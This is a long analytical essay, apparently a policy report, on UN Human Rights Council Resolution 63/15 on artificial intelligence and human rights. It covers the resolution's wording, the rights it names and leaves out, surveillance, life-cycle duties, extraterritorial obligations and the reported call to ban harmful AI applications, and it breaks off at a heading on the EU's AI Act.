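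The objections EconoTimes reports were largely about process. On behalf of the EU, Ireland complained that the text was at odds with a commitment made earlier. It also saw the draft as a way to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks there had taken place. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected to the content because, in its view, the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

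Russia presented the split as one between the West and everyone else. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Алешин, 2026) quotes Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, as saying that the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations. Russia sponsored the draft, and the vote fits its account poorly. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted in favour. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secured funds to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue, and Mexico voted yes but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

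The opposition was unusually large. At the same meeting, a text on international trade passed by 134 to 3. The recorded vote itself was not unusual, since the committee approved 13 texts, 12 of them by vote, and even a draft on sand and dust storms drew three votes against. In 2025 the committee had also voted on a draft that a UN General Assembly report lists as "Information and communications technologies for sustainable development". Only Argentina and the United States opposed it, and Israel abstained, according to the voting record of the UN General Assembly (2025). Western governments other than the United States had therefore been willing to support a UN text on digital technology and development a year earlier.

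The 57 votes do not show opposition to Resolution 63/15, which the Council had adopted without a vote in October. Chumakov argued that AI must not become the monopoly of a few states or companies, and Velez reports a similar concern about concentration in the Council's resolution. Austria and Greece, both members of the European Union, had helped write the Council's text, but the EU objected to the Russian one. Russia's sponsorship probably also mattered, given its war in Ukraine.

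The November vote shows that the Council's consensus settles little about which UN bodies should lead on AI and who should set their agenda. Bangladesh had avoided that question by promising not to create parallel mechanisms. Russia gave a similar assurance in New York, saying that its draft did not duplicate existing processes, but failed to persuade 57 governments.

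## What the resolution says, and which rights it leaves out

Bangladesh and its partners had promised not to create new institutions, so the effect of Resolution 63/15 depends largely on which rights the Council names and whom it asks to act. Two accounts cover the text in some detail. Shany's summary for the Institute for Ethics in AI follows its order and quotes parts of the preamble. The Keystone-ATS report in La Télé is much shorter and phrases most of the content as commands, which can make the resolution seem stricter than it does in Shany's summary.

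### The three parts of the preamble

The Council begins with the sources it builds on, which Shany lists as the two International Covenants, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the Global Digital Compact, the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, UNESCO's work and the Council's own earlier resolutions. The Council also mentions the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the work of OHCHR, the Advisory Committee and the special procedures.

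These sources differ greatly in legal force. The Covenants bind the states that have joined them. The Guiding Principles and the Compact have wide political support but are not binding, and the panel's report is a scientific assessment. Listing them together can help people interpret the Covenants, though it does not turn the other texts into law. The General Assembly adopted the Covenants in 1966, and their articles on privacy and discrimination are very general. A lawyer who argues that a hiring program violates one of these articles can use the newer texts to show what a violation looks like when software makes the decision.

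The second part of the preamble covers how AI may help or harm human rights. Shany lists benefits in health, education, research, access to information and development. Several of these are rights in themselves. For example, software that reads X-rays in a district without a radiologist serves the right to health. The longer list of harms includes damage to particular rights, gaps in access to technology within and between countries, and effects on vulnerable people, languages and cultural diversity.

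In the third part, the Council states its principles. Besides the passage on human dignity and agency, it names transparency, explainability, accountability, accessibility, safeguards, "meaningful human oversight" and effective remedies. It also calls for states and businesses to carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments, for dialogue with many kinds of participants, and for help so that developing countries can participate fully in discussions of AI.

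A call for impact assessment is stronger in an operative paragraph than in the preamble. In December 2023 the General Assembly put such a call in an operative paragraph and addressed it to states, so mentioning it only in the preamble would be a step back.

### Whom the operative paragraphs address

The 23 operative paragraphs begin with general statements. The Council reaffirms that AI can both help and harm human rights and that international law applies to it, but does not call for any action in these statements.

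According to Shany, the Council calls upon states to consider the implications of AI for human rights when they develop regulation, and to take "appropriate measures" against harmful effects. "Calls upon" is a firm verb, but the actions are loosely defined. A labour ministry could review the use of hiring software, decide that its existing equality law is good enough, and change nothing, then fairly claim to have considered the matter and found no further measure appropriate. In the Keystone-ATS version, by contrast, states "must" fight discrimination and other harmful effects, which sounds as if inaction would be a breach.

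The agency also reports that a human must check every decision involving AI, that responsibility must be clear, and that states must ban applications that do not respect human rights. Shany mentions a request for access to information about AI systems.

According to Shany's summary, states' measures should take account of "different national contexts and capacities", a phrase that could weaken several of these demands. It is reasonable for a country with few specialists, which cannot be expected to audit software as a rich one can. But in its 2023 resolution, the Council tied explainability to the level of risk instead. Under a risk-based standard, the same hiring program should meet the same requirements everywhere, whereas if governments rely on national capacity, an applicant's protection could depend on where she applies.

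The Council has a harder time influencing companies, because its members are states and its resolutions mostly address states. It can tell companies what it expects, as it does by calling for due diligence. Under the Guiding Principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, while states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies. Pressure on the maker of a hiring program therefore has to come mainly from a government that turns its duty to protect into law.

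Others have addressed companies more directly. On the day the session opened, Türk said he would write to AI companies and urge them to take immediate steps to reduce risks, Arete News reported. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, says in its *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) that private actors are central at every stage of an AI system's life, and asks them to make safety part of the design.

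The remaining requests concern the UN and international cooperation. La Télé reports that, apart from the debate and the OHCHR report planned for 2027, the Council wants closer cooperation and more coherence between AI initiatives. States, the UN and others "should" also defend digital public goods, which are software, data and other digital resources that anyone may use and adapt. The agency changes from "must" to "should" here, which may reflect a weaker verb in the resolution, but a news summary in another language is poor evidence for that.

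Specialists give different accounts of how strong the text is on the concentration of AI in a few hands. The NGOs in ISHR's statement say that the Council "acknowledges" that development and wealth are highly concentrated, while Velez writes that it "insists" on the need to prevent technical capacities from being concentrated among a few actors. The Council may have done both, describing the concentration in one paragraph and demanding change in another.

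### The rights and groups named

Shany identifies six rights that the Council mentions "explicitly or implicitly" as being at risk, so part of the list is his interpretation. He adds the right to a healthy environment among other possible effects. The table below shows where international texts protect each right. The examples do not come from the resolution.

| Right | Where states have recognised it | Example of a risk from AI |
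|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Both Covenants | A program ranks older applicants lower |
| Privacy | Civil and Political Rights, article 17 | A shop infers a customer's illness from her purchases |
| Expression and access to information | Civil and Political Rights, article 19 | A filter removes lawful posts |
| Participation in public affairs | Civil and Political Rights, article 25 | A fabricated recording of a candidate misleads voters |
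| Freedom from violence and harm | Civil and Political Rights, articles 6, 7 and 9 | Someone makes fake sexual images to threaten a woman |
| Decent labour standards | Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, article 7 | Software sets a pace of work that leaves no time for rest |
| Clean, healthy and sustainable environment | Council resolution of 2021, Assembly resolution of 2022 | A data centre's generators pollute the air nearby |

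Unlike the other rights in this list, the right to a healthy environment appears in neither Covenant. Many national constitutions and some regional treaties protect it, but the UN has recognised it only through resolutions, so a government can dispute its legal status more easily than that of the right to privacy.

A US court is already considering a claim that hiring software discriminates. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, alleging that it discriminated by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and had been turned down every time. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, open to other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies the allegations, and the ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. Unlike a prejudiced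 recruiter at one firm, a flaw in widely used software could affect the same applicant at a hundred firms.

Image-based abuse is a clear example of violence. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people had used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. In a statement the year before, the Freedom Online Coalition had counted creating or possessing intimate images without consent as abuse, as well as sharing them or threatening to. On that view the harm begins when the image is made, so removing it from social media afterwards is not enough.

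The Council discussed freedom of expression separately in June 2026, a few months before the resolution, when Irene Khan, then the special rapporteur on that right, presented her report, *Freedom of expression in new frontiers*. Dolgoff (2026) reports in *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Sphere* that the debate focused on the growing effect of AI and other digital technologies on expression and access to information. Shany groups expression and access to information together in his list.

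By late September Khan had become the UN ambassador for Bangladesh, which led the AI resolution. On 28 September she called for equality and non-discrimination in the development of AI, according to The Bangladesh Today's *Human rights, equality must be ensured in AI development* (2026). She was speaking at an event for the 25th anniversary of the Durban Declaration, a UN text against racism. The speech gave a government's position, whereas she had written her June report as an independent expert.

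Shany singles out children and victims of racism among the people at particular risk. He also reports concern for what the Council calls "low-resources languages", which have little digital text or recorded speech. AI systems learn language from such material, so they tend to work worse where it is scarce. A chatbot may give a speaker of one of these languages wrong answers about her medicine, or a content filter may miss threats against her and delete her harmless posts.

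### Surveillance and freedom of assembly

Shany welcomes the resolution but says it "falls short in several ways". In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (2025), he had argued for a more ambitious step, an international bill of human rights for AI. Any resolution that mainly applies existing rights to a new technology would be modest by comparison.

The NGOs in ISHR's statement regret that the Council does not sufficiently address the harms of AI surveillance or AI's effects on freedom of assembly and association. Shany's list of rights at risk includes neither freedom, which supports the criticism, though the list may be incomplete.

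Police who film a demonstration can use facial recognition to compare each face with a database of identity photographs, even weeks later. Someone who expects this may stay at home, even if the police would never have looked for her. Naming privacy in the resolution does not fully cover this harm, because privacy rules govern what the police may do with her picture, while freedom of assembly protects her ability to attend without fear of punishment.

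In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed Pride marches to be banned and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned ones. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The threat of identification did not stop a very large crowd from marching in Budapest that June, but the law shows that a government may openly use this technology against a peaceful assembly.

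In spring 2026, the Council's own experts warned about surveillance in a joint statement. The signatories included the special rapporteurs on freedom of assembly, privacy, human rights defenders and counter-terrorism, according to CADE's *UN experts warn of digital surveillance risks to human rights*. They said governments and others often use surveillance tools against civil society, journalists, political opponents and minorities, with a "chilling effect", according to Digital Watch's *UN experts warn of growing risks from digital surveillance and AI misuse*. The experts also worried about such tools becoming normal in everyday life, according to JURIST's *UN rights experts concerned over increasing use of intrusive surveillance technologies*. They had timed the statement for RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology due to open in Zambia on 5 May. Its organisers cancelled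 it days beforehand and blamed Chinese pressure over the participation of Taiwanese activists, according to Arete News.

Peace Brigades International UK's *The UK at the Human Rights Council* reports that the NGO Front Line Defenders found surveillance to be among the five most common kinds of attack on human rights defenders. It was especially common against defenders of women's rights and LGBTIQ+ rights. This finding does not show how much of the harm comes from AI, because surveillance can also mean a tapped phone or a car parked outside an office.

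One reply to the NGOs is that the Council has dealt with surveillance elsewhere. Its April 2025 resolution on human rights defenders covers biometric technologies, spyware and internet shutdowns, and requests regional workshops and a report from OHCHR, according to ARTICLE 19's *UN new resolution on human rights defenders*. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression NGO, took part in the negotiations and describes the commitments as strong. This may be why the sponsors of the AI resolution left surveillance out, but that is an inference. But an official who wants to know what the Council expects of AI will probably open the resolution with AI in its title, and may never see the one on defenders. CIVICUS Lens also still counts surveillance among the gaps in the UN's approach to AI governance.

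Another reply, also an inference, is that the sponsors would have lost consensus if the wording had been stronger. Bangladesh had aimed for consensus from the start, and surveillance is a sensitive subject for many governments. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 54th Session* (2023), delivered by the United States, called for safeguards on surveillance technologies on behalf of 59 countries, fewer than a third of the UN's members. A few months earlier, China and India had dissociated themselves from the Council's resolution on new technologies, AFP reported.

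This plausibly explains the thin treatment of surveillance, but it poorly explains the treatment of assembly and association. The Council had named both freedoms in a 2023 resolution that passed without a vote, so repeating them would have carried little risk unless a government objected to them in the private negotiations.

### Marginalised groups

The NGOs also wanted stronger language on how AI "amplifies risks and harms for historically marginalised groups". They probably mean cases like a hiring program that repeats a firm's past bias, but faster and while appearing neutral.

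People can also suffer because the data leave them out. At the Council's summer session, the United Kingdom said that "invisibility in data and policy" was a key factor in discrimination against lesbian, bisexual and queer women and against transgender people, according to Peace Brigades International UK. A system tested only on groups that appear in the records may fail others without anyone noticing. Correcting this is hard because it may require collecting sensitive information about people who have good reason to hide it from their government.

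*The Working Group on the Discrimination of Women and Girls* (Mullen, 2026) reports that, at the same session, the Council's working group on discrimination against women and girls called for AI regulation that takes account of gender. Most speakers in the two-day debate agreed that AI governance should be accountable, transparent, inclusive and non-discriminatory. The states negotiating the AI resolution had therefore heard the case for more specific language only three months earlier.

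Earlier wording was also available in the UN Human Rights Council's 2023 resolution on new technologies, which recognised that the risks of these technologies can affect women and girls disproportionately. It also said that designers of technology should consult people with disabilities, which is more useful than a general expression of concern because it gives designers a task.

The best reply is that the Council adopted other resolutions for some of these groups at the same session. It adopted the resolution on women and girls and digital technologies on the same day as the AI resolution. A day earlier, it adopted the accessibility resolution, which deals with AI and with the needs of ageing populations, according to the Chinese ambassador's summary in Xinhua's report. The adoptions are documented, but the idea that the sponsors of the three texts deliberately divided the subject between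 them is an inference.

Separate resolutions work less well for people who belong to several groups. An older migrant woman with a disability might need passages from three or four texts to describe how a single benefits program harmed her. Naming more groups, particularly LGBTIQ+ people, could also have endangered the consensus, since the Council has renewed the mandate of its expert on sexual orientation and gender identity only through contested votes.

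### Environmental harm

The NGOs were more satisfied with the treatment of the environment, but they asked the core group to "delve more" into the harm AI does to it.

The harm comes mostly from the equipment behind AI. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, many use water for cooling, and their chips are made from mined materials and eventually become waste. The people who are harmed may gain little from the AI. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI ran gas turbines to power a data centre near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood whose residents were already worried about industrial pollution. The company ran them for months before the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. Environmental groups argued that the company had needed permits from the start.

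The Memphis dispute involves two of the NGOs' criticisms, because the pollution affected a group that had long faced discrimination. Impact assessments that examine only an AI system's decisions can miss this kind of harm. An assessor could find that a chatbot treats all its users fairly and still overlook how its power supply affects people who never use it.

A first resolution on AI could hardly cover every subject in depth, and by recognising this harm the Council went further than it had in its 2023 text. If the core group returns to the matter, it could ask states to make companies publish how much electricity and water their data centres use, or to require an assessment of the effects on nearby residents before construction starts.

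## Compliance with international law at every stage of an AI system's life

Harm from an AI system often begins long before anyone uses it. A hiring program that ranks a woman low, for example, acquires its bias in training. States therefore refer in UN texts to a system's life cycle, meaning every stage from the first idea to its withdrawal. The two main accounts of Resolution 63/15 agree that it covers the life cycle but differ on how much it requires. According to the Keystone-ATS report in La Télé, every stage must conform to international law, while Shany's summary for the Institute for Ethics in AI says only that the law "applies".

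### "Applies to" and "must comply with"

If international law applies to an activity, its existing rules for that activity hold, though there may be very few. "Must comply" also suggests that each stage has a standard and that somebody is at fault for not meeting it.

Suppose a company trains a hiring program, discovers that it ranks women low, and deletes it before any employer sees it. The country's treaties against discrimination applied throughout, but no applicant lost a job, and the state has probably not breached any obligation. If every stage must comply with international law, however, the training itself could count as a breach.

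Some binding rules apply to the early stages of an AI system's life. Article 9 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to promote the design and development of accessible information technology "at an early stage". Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful while they are still studying or developing it. These rules are exceptions. Most articles in human rights treaties concern what happens to a person, so they offer little guidance on a system that has not yet affected anyone.

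Neither account quotes the sentence, so its verb remains uncertain. Shany's version is probably closer, because he is an international lawyer and governments usually accept the wording "applies". But states have also accepted "must". *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, 2024) emphasised that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle. If Bangladesh and its partners reused that sentence, Keystone-ATS summarised it fairly.

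In the summer of 2025, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights said that states and companies must comply with human rights standards when they buy and use AI, according to JURIST's *UN says use of artificial intelligence must comply with international human rights*. The group's members are independent experts, so they can use the word "must" without negotiating it.

### The stages named and the stages left out

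The Assembly's definition in 78/265 lists eleven stages: pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. The Council's list, as Shany gives it, has five items. It keeps design, development, deployment and use, adds governance, and drops the other seven. ("Manufacture", in the Keystone-ATS report, is probably a loose rendering of "development".)

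Leaving out evaluation, testing and operation hardly matters, because the first two are normally part of development and operation is difficult to tell apart from use. The omission of sale and procurement matters more, because a government can stop a harmful system at those points by refusing an export licence or declining to buy. The UN Human Rights Council had mentioned both in its 2022 text on military technology. Most governments also acquire AI by buying it, and the Working Group's 2025 report to the Council dealt specifically with states and companies that use AI they did not develop.

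Decommissioning matters because switching off a system does not delete the data it gathered. The Council dealt with this more directly in 2023, when it asked for data to be "collected, used, shared, archived and deleted" in line with states' human rights obligations.

International law still applies to stages that the list omits. Such lists are usually illustrative, and they have varied from text to text without any visible change in states' obligations. In 2021, for example, the UN Human Rights Council included "conception" and "further deployment". Still, a list that included procurement would be more useful to an official writing rules for government purchases.

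Governance is an odd addition to the list of stages, since governments and companies do it throughout a system's life. But including it confirms that rules about AI must themselves respect human rights. For example, a government could not justify jailing a satirist merely by saying it was regulating synthetic media.

### Which law applies

Shany writes that this international law "may include" human rights law, humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and the principles of the UN Charter. His wording leaves it unclear whether the Council lists all three or whether the list is his own reading.

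Human rights treaties are the most useful source of law here. Besides the two Covenants, they include conventions on racial discrimination, children and disability, each with more specific duties. Shany groups the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights with these treaties, although the principles are not binding.

The Charter binds every UN member, including those that have not joined the Covenants. Members pledge to promote human rights and to refrain from using force against each other, but these pledges are too general to guide a ministry in testing software. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, so a government can also cite it against criticism of its surveillance.

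### Whether the resolution covers military AI

Resolution 78/265 covers only non-military systems, but Shany reports no such limit in Resolution 63/15. If the Council does refer to humanitarian law, excluding military AI would make little sense. The general statement that international law applies therefore probably covers military systems, but Shany's summary mentions no paragraph on what armies should do.

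The Council had already addressed the subject in its 2022 text, which it adopted without a vote. It called human rights law and humanitarian law "complementary and mutually reinforcing", and recognised that automated decision-making could contribute to violations of both and that military systems may rely on unrepresentative data. It then asked its Advisory Committee for a study. OHCHR's 2026 study of due diligence also lists harm from military and security uses among the risks of AI, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

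Whether an AI system is lawful can depend on whether human rights law or the law of armed conflict governs its use. Under human rights law, a police officer may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. In an armed conflict, a soldier may attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, as long as the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A program that selects targets might therefore be lawful on a battlefield but unlawful at a police checkpoint. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. Human rights law therefore adds less on targeting in wartime than it would in peacetime.

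Governments discuss military AI in more detail outside the Human Rights Council. In October 2024, 22 states submitted a draft of *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted that December. The adopted text affirms that international law applies to the matters it governs at all stages of the AI life cycle. This wording is more careful than "international law applies to AI" because it allows for matters that the law does not govern.

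*AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes recent UN discussions as a new forum on the subject. States and NGOs met in Geneva for informal exchanges from 15 to 17 June 2026. *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (Privacy International, 2026) sets out what the campaign group asked of them. On 15 June, Türk urged the Human Rights Council to have states regulate autonomous weapons. He said drone strikes had killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan between January and May (Space War, *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*), though that figure does not show how many of the drones used AI. In November, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

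### Who has duties, and how far they reach

A state that joins a human rights treaty is directly responsible for any system that its own police or ministries build, buy or use. It must also protect people from companies by passing adequate laws and enforcing them. A company that trains a discriminatory program may break national law, but it does not breach the treaty, because it is not a party to it. The Council noted in 2022 that all businesses have a responsibility under the Guiding Principles to respect human rights "wherever they operate", but no court can enforce that responsibility as such.

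AI companies often work across several countries. Governments, courts and UN committees disagree on whether the state where a company is based must protect people in other countries from that company's products.

The case for a narrow duty starts with the text of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which each state promises to respect and ensure the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long read this as requiring both conditions, so that it owes nothing under the Covenant to people abroad. On companies, the commentary to the Guiding Principles gives some support. It says that human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, though it does not generally forbid it either. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a climate case that six young people in Portugal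 had brought against their own country and 32 others. It held that being affected by the other countries' emissions did not bring the six within those countries' jurisdiction. A government could likewise argue that training a model at home does not make it answerable to everyone the model affects.

Supporters of a wider duty can cite the International Court of Justice, which found in 2004 that the same Covenant covers what a state does when it exercises jurisdiction outside its territory. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body for that Covenant, also holds that a state owes its duties to anyone within its power or effective control. In 2018 the Committee went further on the right to life, saying that states must regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on that right abroad. Shany, then a member of the Committee,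 helped to draft the passage. The committee for the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights had taken a similar view of companies in 2017, and that Covenant has no clause limiting its duties to a state's territory.

The wider view is well supported for a state's own soldiers and agents abroad. It is weaker for software that a private company exports, because there it rests mainly on the committees' interpretations, which are influential but not binding. It is fairly clear that a state *may* act, as France did in 2021 when judges placed the company Amesys under formal investigation for complicity in torture over surveillance technology sold to Libya. Whether a state *must* act is unsettled. A statement that international law applies to development and deployment does not resolve this question, because both sides can agree with it.

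### A face recognition system made in four countries

Face recognition shows what these disagreements mean in practice. The NGOs in ISHR's statement are concerned about the "design and application" of AI for surveillance, so their concern also extends beyond its use. A typical face recognition system converts a photograph of a face into a string of numbers and compares it with those for faces in a database. Workers in one country might label the photographs, a developer in another might train the model, a company might sell it from a third, and police in a fourth might use it.

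| Stage | Rights at stake | Responsible state | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Fair working conditions; privacy of the people pictured | Where the labellers work | The people pictured may live anywhere and know nothing of it |
| Training | Non-discrimination | Where the developer works | Nobody has yet suffered the harm, so nobody can complain |
| Sale | Privacy and free assembly of people abroad | Where the seller is based | Its duty to people abroad is disputed |
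| Police use | Privacy, liberty and free assembly | The police's own state | The police may not know how the system was made, or may want to misuse it |

The labellers draw boxes around faces and mark which photographs show the same person. A labour inspector can check their pay and hours, but the photographs are harder to control. Microsoft published a collection of about 10 million images of some 100,000 people, gathered from the web. It withdrew the collection in 2019, but by then developers in several countries had copies. The state where the labellers work could hardly have protected all the people pictured, most of whom had no connection with that state.

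The choice of training photographs can make a face recognition system less accurate for some groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. When comparing one photograph with another, many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, and the institute suggested that more diverse training data might be the reason. A developer might therefore build a system that works well at home but fails in the country that buys it, and the developer's own regulator would have little reason to notice.

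When a company sells an AI system abroad, the exporting state can require a licence, but it might not. The European Union's AI Act tightly restricts police use of live face recognition in public places within the Union, but it does not stop a European company from selling the same system to a police force elsewhere. Allowing such a sale is a policy choice on the narrow view of states' duties abroad, but on the wider view it could breach international law if the seller's government could foresee that the buyer would use the system to hunt down protesters.

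Responsibility is clearest at the last stage because the police are part of the state, and they cannot shift it to the supplier. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England found that South Wales Police had broken equality law by failing to check whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty. A force can avoid the problem by demanding the information before it signs a contract, which is another reason to regret that the Council's list omits procurement.

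Even when a state is clearly responsible for a violation, the victim may not get a remedy. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to privacy and freedom of expression. Police had used face recognition to identify and then find him after he carried a cardboard figure of a protester on the Moscow metro. By the time of the ruling, Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights.

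### Models whose uses nobody can list

Everyone who develops, sells or uses a face recognition system knows its purpose. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, can translate a letter, screen job applicants or draft a threat, and its developer cannot foresee every use. It is more workable to judge compliance with international law by what each developer, seller and user did, and whether the harm was foreseeable, than to require that nobody could use the model unlawfully, a test hardly any model would pass. For example, a developer can foresee that employers will use a model to sort job applications, even without knowing which employer will misuse it, and can test for bias before release.

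After release, a developer's control over a model depends on how it offers the model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can monitor use and cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the numerical parameters that training produced, and anyone can download the model, change it and run it privately. The developer can't recall these copies, so it can do little to decommission the model. Someone who retrains a copy to recognise faces also returns it to the development stage, perhaps years after the first release and in another country.

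The Guiding Principles fit freely downloadable AI models poorly. As the Council summarised them in 2023, companies should try to prevent harm "directly linked" to their products through their business relationships, even if they did not contribute to it. But a person who downloads a free model anonymously may have no business relationship with its developer. The developer would still be responsible for what it could have prevented before publication, such as training on unlawfully obtained photographs. The state where someone later adapts or uses the model would have to deal with most other harms.

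Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model generally takes on a developer's duties for its changes if making them takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. This gives companies a specific threshold, but it doesn't measure danger. A small amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards and would fall far below the threshold.

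## The reported call to ban AI applications that do not respect human rights

The most drastic demand in the press reports on Resolution 63/15 is a ban. Keystone-ATS wrote, in a report published by La Télé, that "toute application qui n'honorerait pas les droits humains doit être bannie" (any application that does not honour human rights must be banned). The agency did not say who must impose the ban, who decides whether an application honours human rights, or how serious a failure has to be. The operative paragraph has not been found, so it is not known how strongly the call is worded, whom it addresses or what threshold it sets. Shany's summary for the Institute for Ethics in AI describes a looser demand, that states take "appropriate measures" against harmful effects, of which a ban would be only one.

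The agency's report opens by saying that harm to individuals caused by AI systems must be prevented. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly called on states, in a single sub-paragraph, to stop AI systems from harming individuals and to "refrain from or cease" using certain applications. Given the similarity, Bangladesh and its partners may well have reused that sub-paragraph, in which case "banned" is probably a journalist's shorthand for "refrain from or cease".

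This is an inference, but others have shortened the same language. When the Assembly repeated it in March 2024, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *UN adopts first AI resolution focused on safety* (2024) that the UN wanted countries to stop using AI in ways that "violate or pose risks to" human rights law. The Assembly had objected only to "undue" risks. Almost any useful technology poses some risk, so leaving out that word makes the demand far broader.

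### From "ban" to "refrain from or cease"

The proposal for a ban came from a 2021 report on AI and privacy by OHCHR, then headed by Michelle Bachelet. The Council had requested the report two years earlier. It recommended that states expressly ban AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, and gave social scoring by governments as an example. It also recommended a moratorium on the sale and use of systems that carry a high risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist. It called for a moratorium on face recognition and similar technologies in public places.

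These measures would affect the biased hiring program differently. A ban forbids the program, and the maker can sell it again only if the law changes. A moratorium forbids it until the maker shows that it has fixed the bias. If an employer ceases to use the program, other employers can still buy it. If the employer has only a duty to mitigate, it can keep using the program while it reduces the bias, and some applicants will be unfairly rejected in the meantime.

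Governments in the General Assembly accepted less than OHCHR had proposed. In the December 2023 resolution, they named two kinds of application to "refrain from or cease" using: those that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" and those that pose "undue risks" to human rights. In both cases, this applies "unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place. The resolution combined OHCHR's proposed ban and moratorium in one sentence, without using the words "ban" or "moratorium".

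The Assembly's version covers the use of AI but not its sale, so a government could stop using a system at home and still let its companies export it. It also treats states mainly as users, so a state can comply by switching off its own system without passing a law against private use of the same system. Elsewhere in the resolution, the Assembly calls upon states to "consider" legislation with effective sanctions, which is a much weaker demand than OHCHR's. The condition about safeguards also makes little sense for a system that is impossible to run lawfully, because no safeguard could make it lawful. The Assembly therefore adopted something closer to a moratorium on use than to a ban.

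In March 2024 the UN General Assembly repeated the call without the "unless and until" condition and added a reference to people in vulnerable situations. This wording is stricter. In *UN*, ARTICLE 19's response to the March resolution, civil society groups urged states to use the December and March resolutions together. That is sensible advice, but together the two texts leave it unclear whether a system can return to use once its safeguards improve.

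If the Council copied one of these versions in 2026, it was more likely the December 2023 one, because the corresponding paragraph of March 2024 does not mention preventing harm to individuals. In that case, a government that had stopped using a system could resume once it had put safeguards in place, and would presumably judge for itself whether they were adequate.

### Three tests and four systems

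The Assembly's language contains two tests, impossibility and undue risk. The Keystone-ATS sentence suggests a third, which is whether an application fails to respect human rights in actual use. The choice of test matters much more for some systems than for others.

Social scoring by a government fails all three. For example, an agency might combine a man's unpaid fines, friendships and online posts into one number that decides whether he can rent a flat or board a train. The purpose of such a system is to punish people in one part of life for lawful conduct in another, so making it more accurate would not make it better. Social scoring is hard to define, however. A bank's credit score also rates people on their past, but it uses financial records for a financial decision, and legislators who ban social scoring have to specify how the two differ.

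Emotion recognition in asylum interviews is a closer case. Some developers have offered software that is supposed to detect from a person's face whether she is afraid or lying. A 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that facial movements are not a reliable guide to what someone feels. A woman describing torture may look calm or even smile. If the method does not work, more training data will not fix it, and a wrong refusal can send her back to her persecutors. There is a strong case that this use cannot be reconciled with human rights law, but it depends on current psychological research, and a supplier could answer that its product only prompts the officer to ask another question. That answer is much weaker under the undue-risk test, because the harm from an error is so severe that the supplier should have to show that the tool works before any officer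 relies on it.

Police could lawfully use live face recognition at a protest if, for example, they had good evidence that a particular armed man was on his way there, searched the crowd for him alone, and deleted every other face at once. If they use the same cameras to identify peaceful demonstrators, they violate those people's rights. In the December 2023 resolution, the Assembly also called upon states not to use digital technologies to "unlawfully or arbitrarily surveil" people, and it specifically mentioned peaceful assemblies.

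Demonstrators cannot see which of these two searches the police are running, and may stay away in either case. That is a good argument for treating the risk as undue until someone independent can check. It also suggests why the NGOs in ISHR's statement wanted surveillance addressed more fully, because under a general clause the police are likely to be the first to judge their own use of cameras.

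A chatbot that sometimes advises women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men discriminates in those conversations. If every application that ever fails in this way "must be banned", as the Keystone-ATS sentence seems to require, few large chatbots could remain in use, because no developer can guarantee that a model will never do it. This is the main reason to doubt that the Council meant the sentence literally. The impossibility test, by contrast, is too lenient, since the chatbot would pass because it could behave lawfully.

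Whether the chatbot poses an undue risk depends on what people use it for. If they use it for help with a covering letter, the developer probably only needs to measure and reduce the bias. An employer that uses the same model to rank applicants should stop until it can show that the rankings are fair.

Undue risk is the most useful of the tests in these cases, but only if someone decides how much risk is undue. A legislature can set that limit in advance for named practices, or a court can set it afterwards for a single system.

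### The bans in the EU's AI Act

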